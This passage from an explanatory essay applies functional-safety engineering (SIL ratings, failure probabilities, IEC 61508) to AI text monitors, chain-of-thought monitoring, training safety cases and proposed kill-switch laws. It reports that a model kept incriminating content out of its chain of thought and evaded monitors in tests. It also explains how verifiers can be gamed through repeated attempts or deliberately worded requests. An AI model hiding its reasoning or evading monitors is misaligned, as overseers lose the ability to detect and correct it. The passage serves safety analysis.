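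They set the threshold using labelled examples, much as Sinha and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. This limits the rate of missed detections on average over many possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of those sets. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, it needs about 300 unsafe examples with none missed. The same method can limit false alarms instead.

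The first tests used mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. The other tests used two collections of harmful exchanges: Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, and FineHarm, which contains single exchanges. In the results below, the monitor had a limit on false alarms:

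| Text | Source of the score | Unsafe texts missed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by Mistral, false-alarm limit near 30% | A model trained to check mathematical steps | Under 10% | Over 10 |
| The same | Mistral's confidence in its own words | About 50% | About 2 |
| FineHarm | A model trained on FineHarm | Close to none | Not stated precisely |
| Red-teaming conversations | Llama Guard, a general safety filter | Over 20% | Under 5 |

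False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, except with a more complex monitor included for comparison, which exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers. When Schirmer and colleagues limited missed detections instead, these also stayed within the limit, but false alarms were frequent at the strictest settings, especially with Claude.

The monitor in the first row of the table would just reach the SIL 1 band if missed texts were the only failures, but it would also stop up to about three in ten correct solutions. In the last two rows, the miss rate depends heavily on the verifier. A filter trained for the same kind of text missed almost nothing, while a general one missed more than a fifth.

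These figures are also more lenient than they look, because a detection counts as missed only if the monitor never raised an alarm. Even an alarm on the last sentence counts as a success. On the mathematics problems, the simple monitor's correct alarms came about halfway through the text on average, earlier than those of the more complex monitors. That is soon enough to withhold a wrong answer but may be too late to stop a payment that an agent made in its second step.

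The guarantee assumes that the examples are correctly labeled and come from the same distribution as the texts the verifier scores in use. Both conditions are hard to ensure for an agent. Its tasks change, a new version writes differently, and someone may deliberately word a request to get a high score from the verifier. If the agent is allowed to rewrite a rejected text and try again, a limit that holds for one text no longer holds for the series of attempts. The tests covered mathematics and conversation, not agents that act on computers.

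### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from such tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

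One figure in Astra's favour is that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the number of flags is the number of demands (cases of serious misbehaviour) multiplied by the monitor's coverage, and both may have changed. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90% of the cases, which gives 90 flags and 10 misses. If Astra produced 45 flags at a coverage of 60%, it misbehaved 75 times and the monitor missed 30 cases, three times as many as for Sol, even though the number of flags halved.

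These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest a real improvement. But if the flags come from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, they are not enough on their own to show whether the improvement is real. Similarly, in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulator, the monitor protected the better driver less well.

The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI's technical staff, who is "deeply worried" by the trend and currently sees no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, OpenAI has since proposed in response that developers share limits on how capable models may become. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would define the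 limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures the controller's ability, so somebody would still have to measure the monitor's miss rate.

OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer. A functional safety engineer would instead assign the whole safety requirement to the monitor and leave the learned controller unrated. OpenAI's approach may be the only practical one when the monitor is also learned, but it relies mostly on the component that is hardest to verify.

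### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, the kind of argument set out earlier for the truck. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

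卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone other than its author looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

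The automatic pause is sensible because the system defaults to the safe state when nobody responds. It would not by itself have stopped the September run, where a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's own managers hold the veto, although auditors are to have enough access to check the case. IEC 61508 would require an assessor from a separate organisation at its highest safety integrity level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also leave out deployment.

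The larger difference from the truck's safety case is the top claim. The truck's operator tolerates one collision in 200 years, and every other number follows from that. The published accounts of OpenAI's guidelines give no tolerable frequency of harm, so they provide no basis for deriving a required failure rate for the monitor or the stop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate on safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

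### Laws that would require a stop

A panel convened by California's governor recommended in November 2026 that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent bodies would test the procedures regularly, and that the panel acknowledged in its report how hard it is to disable models already running on outside servers. The developer has no actuator path to those models.

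The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems offered to others, so it might not cover an unreleased research model.

As reported, neither proposal states how often the stop may fail. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains unclear what such a switch would shut off and when its use would be justified. The specification of any safety function starts with these two items. A standards body might define both, and thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027.

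### Cutting a cable and judging a text

Engineers can rate some stop functions for computer agents by conventional means. Two relays that cut the power to a rack of servers, or to its network switch, are the same kind of hardware as the two relays described earlier, with a PFD of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. The trigger can also be simple, such as a timer that cuts the connection unless a person renews it every hour, or a counter that cuts it after a fixed amount of outgoing data. The whole function, from trigger to relay, could then have a SIL for the hazard "data leaves the building after the limit".

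Such functions miss most of what people fear from agents, because an agent can order the wrong goods or write insecure code without exceeding any data limit. But a rating covers only its defined hazard, just as the rating of the truck's scanner doesn't cover whether a pallet is going to the right dock.

SIL 1 permits a PFD of up to 0.1, so if a text monitor that misses 20% of demands triggers the same relays, the whole function is below SIL 1, however good the relays are. Schirmer and colleagues' method yields a bound on misses that supporters of text monitors could use to argue for SIL 1. Such a bound might hold for a frozen model doing one narrow task. For a general agent, nobody can yet show that the examples represent what it will write next year, and the development process does not provide the evidence that IEC 61508 expects against design errors.

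A designer can still use a text monitor to reduce the number of demands on a rated stop. IEC 61511 limits the credit for an unrated control system to a factor below 10, which is a cautious precedent. Llama Guard's misses on the red-teaming conversations would justify a stricter limit, a factor below 5.
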